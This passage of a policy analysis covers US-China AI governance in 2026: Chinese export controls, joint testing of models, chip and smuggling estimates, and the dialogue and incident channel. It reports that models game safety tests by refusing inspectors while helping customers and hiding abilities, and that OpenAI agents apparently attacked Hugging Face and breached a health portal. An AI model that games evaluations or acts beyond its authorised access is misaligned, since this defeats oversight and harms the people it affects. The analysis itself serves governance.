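Even so, Beijing has begun to consider limits of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban the export of certain AI technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Companies would also need a licence to export the parameters of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

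- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP by late October, but four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk.

Some companies have acted before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship model without publishing the parameters, while Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities before release.

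This is the best evidence that China might negotiate about release, but the draft falls far short of the ban a treaty would need. It exempts technology that is already public, and Akin notes that further open-source releases might get automatic approval. None of the AI entries Akin lists covers help with pathogens, although a separate biomedical entry would prohibit the export of methods for giving pathogens new abilities. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. A treaty could use the same licensing system, but Beijing would have to add a test of biological ability and apply it to open-weight releases.

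A less burdensome compromise would be to publish models that lack the dangerous knowledge. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data is cheap for what it achieves, though imperfect. If the same approach worked in biology, Chinese companies could keep publishing their models, and inspectors would test a model's knowledge instead of its refusals. This seems the most promising way to reconcile a use ban with open release, but it needs good tests of ability, and a user might later train the model on the material its developer had left out.

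The ban would also have to cover more than chatbots. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised genetic models, which can be relatively small, to design viruses that infect bacteria. A rule for general-purpose models alone would miss a dangerous tool of this kind. Testing each program separately could also miss what several can do together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools, from planning an experiment to automating the laboratory work.

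### Easy to sign, hard to check

People who expect a use ban to come first point out that terrorists and criminals threaten both countries. The Chinese government shares this concern. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry justifying the draft controls partly by the risk that non-state actors will misuse AI. That makes a refusal rule relatively easy for both governments to accept, at least for models that companies offer through their own services. A release ban would be harder for China to accept because it would limit Chinese companies' business strategy.

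A state-use ban would be the easiest to sign, because both governments have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, but it would also be the hardest to check. Chinese developers have several models with about a trillion parameters. Stored at one byte per parameter, such a model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep undeclared is 16 H100 chips, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a government laboratory could run the model on one in secret. The laboratory could download the model for free, and the chips would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars.

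A training cluster of 10,000 H100s, by comparison, uses about 600 times as much electricity and gives off enough heat for a satellite to detect. Both countries would give up far more under a halt than under a use ban, but a government that broke the halt by training on this scale would leave much larger physical traces.

A state-use ban without checks would be a poor first step towards a halt, even if both governments accepted it. Governments usually build trust by watching each other keep smaller promises, and neither could tell whether the other was keeping this one. A refusal rule would be a better first step because each side could test the other's models and learn how the other government responded when a model failed.

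### Testing each other's models

The American and British governments have already shown that they can test a model together quickly. In July 2026, America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models, with their outer filters switched off, averaged 28.5 steps.

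The two institutes published these results a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's target date for publishing the parameters. Tests can therefore be fast enough to inform a decision about open release, if the developer must wait for them. Political delay may be the bigger problem. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results were then held up for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

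Britain and the United States are allies, and they were testing another country's model. Washington and Beijing could most easily begin with open-weight models, which either can download and examine without permission. These are also the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. Chinese testers would need the developer's cooperation to examine closed American models, and Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release because of its cyber abilities. Testing only downloadable models would mean testing mostly Chinese ones, which Beijing could reasonably call unfair.

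The tests are sensitive too, because a list of biological questions reveals what experts consider most dangerous. Harack and colleagues think states can already share knowledge about AI risks, as long as the sender accepts that the recipient might misuse it. The United States and China could reduce this risk by keeping their questions secret and exchanging only overall scores, but each would then have to partly trust the other's scores.

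Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went within a few months from almost never showing signs of recognising tests to nearly matching American ones. A model might refuse a dangerous request from an inspector but answer the same request from a customer. It might also hide an ability that would have stopped its release.

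Incident reports after a model's release could reveal some failures that tests miss, but foreign governments may never see the reports. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either. Z.ai removed from its website a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Joint testing would be more reliable if Washington and Beijing also agreed to use the incident channel to tell each other when a model had given someone real help with a biological weapon.

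## Chip and data-centre figures: who could continue in secret or outside an agreement

A government that broke a halt, or never joined one, could train only as much as its chips allowed. Testing finished models would not reveal that limit, so negotiators would need to know how many AI chips each country has and how many are undeclared.

### Where the compute is

The world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter now doubles every nine months. Gan's model of a pause assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the response window might shrink more slowly than he calculated.

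According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares are based partly on customs records, which show where an importer declared a chip but not where a smuggler took it next or who uses it over the internet.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 11 per cent, counted by owner and measured by power use. The data come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which leaves out smuggled chips, does not record where the others are, and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI reported that an older count, of clusters by location, gave China 15 per cent and the United States about three-quarters in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds, because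 they include only systems that researchers could verify.

China is far behind in all of these counts, but its lead also gives the United States more room to cheat. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of American compute, they would miss about 120,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has at its big data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and needs 170 megawatts of power. Analysts used satellite pictures to work out when each building opened, because cooling fans show up as coloured smears when they are turning. The site has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It needs about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as the 10-megawatt site described earlier, which held 10,000. A secret site full of Huawei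 chips like these would therefore reach 10 megawatts, the level at which satellite searches start to work well, with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.

### The chips China makes

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, most of them far more powerful than Huawei's. In H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

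Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a chip's processor. Epoch estimates that about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 or so depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower type. Epoch assumes the stockpile runs out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

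The estimate is based on a model of memory supplies, so a stockpile unknown to Epoch would make it too low. It also leaves out China's other chip designers. On the other hand, H100-equivalents compare chips by their specifications, and Huawei's chips probably achieve less in use because its software is less mature. They are still good enough for some frontier work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips have begun to power training runs.

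Export controls can keep China behind the United States in AI and still come nowhere near stopping it from breaking a low ceiling on training compute. Huawei's production is small by the standards of an AI race, but one per cent of its 2026 output, or 8,800 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty to halt AI development, in a little over three days.

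### Smuggled chips

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That would be roughly a third of China's compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch's published figure blends two estimates. For the first, Epoch added up cases of missing or diverted chips from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated claims, then assumed that journalists and the authorities had discovered about a quarter of all diversion, though the true share might be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave about 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got about 700,000.

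Both calculations depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. The known cases are also few. Accusations against employees of the server maker Supermicro and suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk extended that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method to calculate grey-market sales. Trade records are a better cross-check. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

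These chips would be a serious problem for a halt. Plan A assumes that governments could account for 98.5 per cent of the world's chips, but Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips alone make up about 3 per cent of world compute. Plan A's figure would be possible only if China declared at least half of them. Sales records would help little, because they place these chips in the countries from which they disappeared. The Chinese authorities could probably find many of the buyers, because reselling the chips is legal in China and sellers advertise them.

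### Licensed and rented chips

In January 2026 the United States began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains that sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

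Far fewer chips than that arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese companies had licences but hardly any had chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of the chip family that includes the H200 in the quarter to 25 October, and stopped shipping without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

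For a negotiator, the chips in Hong Kong matter more than the sales figure. Chips in storage use no electricity and give off no heat, so satellites cannot find them, and inspectors who visited only data centres would miss them. China could start using them during a breakout. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in also suggests that access to American chips would be a weaker concession than many Americans assume.

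Cloud companies do not publish how much compute Chinese customers rent from them or, apparently, give the figure to the US government, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 may change this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use.

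The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A customer who rented just under that could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks, and could rent from several unconnected data centres. A treaty with a low ceiling would need a stricter limit but could use the same customer checks. China's Foreign Ministry said the new rules broke understandings between the two governments, and it promised countermeasures.

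The next table shows how long various groups of Chinese chips would take to train a model if one project could use them all. It uses the H100 speed assumed earlier for hidden clusters. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would be about five times as large as the biggest Chinese run known in October.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s at one large internet company | 10,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
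| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| Smuggled chips, low estimate | 290,000 | 10 days | 3 months |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| Smuggled chips, central estimate | 660,000 | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | 3 days | 5 weeks |
| Smuggled chips, high estimate | 1,600,000 | 2 days | 18 days |

No secret project could realistically use all the smuggled chips, because they belong to many owners in many places. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide at most 100,000 H100-equivalents. With that many, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly ten months. Inspectors who expected a hidden project of that size would have a fair chance of enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but almost no chance of enforcing one of 10²⁴.

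### The gap between American and Chinese models

China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, yet its models are only months behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

Neither figure measures the gap between the two countries, though people often treat them as if they do. Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish some too, and some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. The British figure covers a single field, and the gap can be smaller in hacking than in biology or in automating AI research. Outside testers also can't measure models they aren't allowed to use, so a secret lead on either side would not appear in the results.

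The small gap makes the American government reluctant to give anything up. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate committee that chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Chhabra works for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. He also accuses those developers of training their models to imitate American ones, which would help explain how they stay so close with so little compute. A government that accepted his argument would be afraid to trade chips for a promise, because it could not take the chips back if China broke the promise.

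China has the opposite fear. Chhabra quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and seize the initiative in AI. A halt would freeze that gap, perhaps when Chinese developers thought they were about to close it.

Compute forecasts could affect when Beijing is willing to sign. If Epoch is right that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia until 2028, an early halt would leave China in a better position than a later one. But Europe 2031 assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that China's share of world compute will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031. A Chinese leader who believed that would have a reason to wait.

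The compute figures also suggest that the United States would have less time to react to a breakout than Gan calculated. His main example gives the follower the equivalent of only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. With a seventh of the leader's compute, used equally well, the follower's research would go nearly three times as fast as in that example.

### Countries that might stay outside

Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18 per cent of AI compute. Few of them could build a frontier model soon, but some could help others do so.

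**The Gulf states** could host the work. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large data centres planned outside the United States, China and Europe. That would power about 24 million H100s, more than Stanford counts worldwide, but developers may never finish many of these sites. The United States also has strong leverage over the Gulf states because it decides who gets the chips. It began requiring licences for chips sent to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rules restored licence requirements for their group of countries. Licensing can block new chips but cannot remove those already there, so during a halt a Gulf government that stayed outside the agreement could rent them to a developer from a country that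 had signed.

American chip restrictions also cover **Russia**, whose power over an agreement is mainly political. It could veto United Nations sanctions on a violator, as it vetoed the extension of the chemical weapons investigation in Syria. A coalition could impose its own sanctions without Russia's vote, but a threat to strike Russian data centres would hardly be credible. China's membership would therefore matter for limiting Russia's access to chips as well as for restraining China itself, because China is best placed to sell or rent chips to Russia.

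**North Korea** would be more dangerous stealing AI models than training its own. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, so its hackers can break into well-funded companies. Training a frontier model would take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but 16 H100s can run a stolen model with a trillion parameters. A halt would give North Korea more time to steal the best existing models, and limits on training wouldn't prevent the theft. Developers would need to guard their stored models throughout the halt.

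### Enforcing a halt without every country

MIRI argues that a coalition could enforce a halt even if some countries refused to join, because the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML. If the United States, China and their close partners controlled these companies, a holdout could neither buy new chips nor make competitive ones. Its existing chips would gradually break down or become obsolete.

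The coalition would also check how customers used its cloud services, so that a country outside the agreement could not rent computing power from chips it was unable to buy. Ownership is concentrated enough to make this practical. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The draft treaty's limits on research would also apply to members' citizens abroad. In addition to the sanctions and sabotage in that draft, MIRI suggests that members ban AI services from countries that refuse to join.

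MIRI admits several weaknesses besides the emigration of researchers. A member might secretly move its own work to a non-member country, and small states might not want to pay for monitoring. Better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though MIRI expects that this would take many years for a holdout with little compute.

That last expectation is uncertain. If a holdout lost a fifth of its chips every year while the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, its remaining chips could still do 2.4 times as much as the year before. The compute needed should fall more slowly during a halt, when most researchers would have stopped, but MIRI's plan therefore depends on limiting research as much as on controlling chips.

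MIRI's proposal would also require a country that left the coalition to spend 12 months helping to dismantle its chip clusters. A small country might comply under pressure, but the United States or China would be very unlikely to if it was leaving in order to race.

Critics answer that chip controls are evaded, push the target country to develop its own chips, and look like containment. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes how restricted chips still reach China through opaque networks of sellers and resale in other countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China to restrict exports of critical minerals, and encouraged Huawei to rebuild the supply chain at home. It adds that the controls have blocked progress on international AI safety rules, which cannot work without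 China.

The evidence that chips leak into China is strong, since smuggling may have supplied a third of the country's compute. The argument that China can substitute its own chips is weaker so far. Huawei has nearly doubled its production in a year, but about a third of its 2026 chips need foreign memory, and its total output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. The charge of containment is the most damaging for an agreement, because MIRI's plan works only if China joins the coalition. If China stayed out, it would be the largest holdout and would already have about a tenth of the world's compute and its own chip industry.

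If China did join, the same controls would work much better. Chinese police could look for smuggled chips, and the controls would cover Huawei's factories. Other countries might then feel contained by the two powers together. The United States has already had trouble with its own worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into tiers and set who could import advanced chips and how many. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called it sweeping and interventionist. The Trump administration withdrew it within months and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same rules that require new licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

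## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

MIRI's coalition would have to start with an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. Their record since then shows what they have been able to promise each other.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, helped lead the American side for the National Security Council. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again while Biden was president.

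In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but each government published the one-sentence statement in its own account of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it.

The Lima text covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could let AI interpret radar warnings and recommend a strike without violating it. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control over every action "critical to informing and executing" that decision. Neither Washington nor Beijing was known to want a machine to make the decision, so both gave up little by agreeing. Still, the agreement shows that Beijing will accept a limit on a military use of AI when the limit applies equally to both countries and needs no inspectors.

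### Declarations at summits and the United Nations

The two governments have also had to decide whether to support texts that many countries negotiated together. None of these texts is binding.

| Text | What it asks of governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Recognise that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and cooperate on the risks | Signed | Signed |
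| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Promote safe AI for economic development | Proposed it | Supported it |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work out when the risks of a frontier model are too severe | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Help poorer countries to use AI | Supported it | Proposed it |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Declined | Signed |
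| Declaration on military AI at A Coruña, February 2026 | Keep humans responsible for weapons that use AI | Declined | Declined |
| UN vote on a scientific panel, February 2026 | Appoint 40 experts to assess AI | Voted against | Voted for |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Cooperate voluntarily on secure and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed |

Both governments have supported the vaguest texts. The Seoul statement came closest to rules on development, because its signatories would have to say which abilities make a model too dangerous, such as helping terrorists build biological weapons. China attended the meeting but did not sign the statement. At the same summit, however, the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined 15 other companies in a voluntary public promise to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds.

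The United States has become more hostile to multilateral texts since Trump returned to office. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. This disagreement would matter greatly for a worldwide halt, because the two governments would have to agree on who runs it. So far it has not stopped China from negotiating directly with Washington.

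### The Beijing summit, May 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol for AI safety. He said they could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. The two countries later set up the dialogue, which only requires them to meet, whereas a protocol suggests procedures that both must follow.

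Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found a similar mismatch between the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole. Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, took the more hopeful view that the summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

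In July, former American officials argued that the talks would show Washington how far China had advanced in AI and where it was vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may help win over sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials, who can read it too, a reason to reveal as little as possible.

### One dialogue with two names

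He Lifeng and Bessent held the first AI session in September, during trade talks that also covered tariffs, according to the Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published the results on 25 September, and China's Commerce Ministry issued a statement on the AI talks on 28 September. The table compares the American text, as Berkowitz reports it, with the Chinese text in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

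| | White House | Chinese Commerce Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Place in the relationship | An outcome of the leaders' summit | Part of the existing talks on trade |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | Before the end of November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

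According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's Commerce Ministry still called it AI. The two texts probably mean the same thing, but a reader who took "super intelligence" in its older sense would think the channel covers only systems that do not exist yet. That ambiguity is harmless in a hotline, but a treaty limiting training would need one definition in both languages.

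The link to trade could matter more than the name, because it gives the dialogue two senior leaders, the same pair that Bishop proposed. But neither man runs his country's army or regulates its AI companies. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, just as China broke off nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over US weapons sales to Taiwan. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia.

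### Which incidents would count

The governments have published almost nothing about how the incident channel would work. As of mid-November, they had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The most detailed Chinese list of open questions comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?") reports that negotiators ran short of time in September and left the specifics for the next round. They would first have to define a major risk and decide which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would also have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a party fails to report.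 The last point goes further than anything in either government's text, because a penalty for failing to report would make reporting an obligation. The account often reflects official thinking, but its list is not a Chinese negotiating position.

American specialists have suggested two thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Earlier talks had considered a third threshold, incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

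These thresholds would have applied differently to the incidents of 2026. Triolo's trigger would have required a warning to Beijing after the July attack on Hugging Face, but Chan's might not have, because the attack did little harm. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither the United States nor China was the victim, so Triolo's trigger, read literally, would not have covered the breach. A low threshold would produce more warnings, but it would also give both sides practice using the channel before a crisis.

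Late warnings would be a problem under any threshold. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's report. Washington could not have warned Beijing about something the developer had not yet discovered. Triolo therefore thinks both governments first need domestic rules requiring large companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. California already has such a rule for large developers. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could go first and build trust while Washington moved more slowly. A state cannot sign a treaty, but California's reporting rules could give the two governments a starting definition of a serious incident.

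The governments may also disagree about whose accidents matter. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Bessent said in November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. The July attack contradicts this. He seems to have meant attacks by criminals who use Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing and the developer might both be unaware of such an attack. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel suits accidents much better, since a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it.

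Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The two countries' armed forces already have ways to talk to each other. Defence officials held two days of crisis communication talks in Washington in early November, and a group that works to prevent dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A channel run by the Treasury and a Chinese vice premier would need a link to these military contacts, because relaying news of an accident in a weapons system through trade officials would take too long.

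### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared dangers and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

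Bessent expected the exchange of practices to cover model testing and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The exchange could help both countries notice dangerous models earlier, but Bessent did not commit to slowing development. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

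At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called on both countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). ifeng attributes the plans for an incident channel and an exchange of testing practices to Bessent alone.

In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri went further and argued that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a shared duty would be a development rule, and neither government has publicly offered one.

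### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

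The two phrases describe different limits. The first would require a person to approve each target that a drone selected, while the second would let a commander order an operation and leave the individual targets to machines. Bessent probably meant the second, weaker limit, because he went on to say that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The American armed forces are not giving up autonomous warfare. Frudd reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

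The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention military decisions. The Korea Times lists United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts as topics in the two leaders' joint statement with Putin, but not military AI. A sentence about it in that statement would have made Bessent's promise much firmer.

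Even a written rule would need to define human involvement, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

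Trump went somewhat further in his own remarks after the summit. Frudd reports him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This is the nearest Trump has come to endorsing shared development rules. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, because he had just told the same summit that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI.

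### The November round

The two governments had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Their staff had been preparing the agenda and participant list. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result, and it was unclear whether the session had taken place. They may have met without announcing it, or counted the conversations in Shenzhen as the promised meeting. If they did neither, they missed the only deadline in their September texts.

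The end of November was a bad time for it, soon after the new American rules on remote access to chips. On 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI with those rules, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports. The ministry, which speaks for the trade talks that include the AI dialogue, also objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets.

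### Written, oral and binding commitments

| Level | What the two governments have accepted | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A dialogue and an incident channel | Written, in separate texts; the channel was not yet working in mid-November |
| Use ban | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in each government's account of the 2024 meeting |
| Use ban | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Oral, by Bessent's account |
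| Development rules | None; Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | None |
| Pace limit | None | None |
| Halt | None | None |

Neither government has presented any of these commitments as legally binding. A spoken promise can bind a state, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to one that its foreign minister had made to a Danish diplomat. But a promise is binding only if the state meant it to be, and neither Trump nor Xi has suggested that he intended to bind his country. None of the commitments in the table went to the US Senate as a treaty, so a new president could drop them all without a vote.

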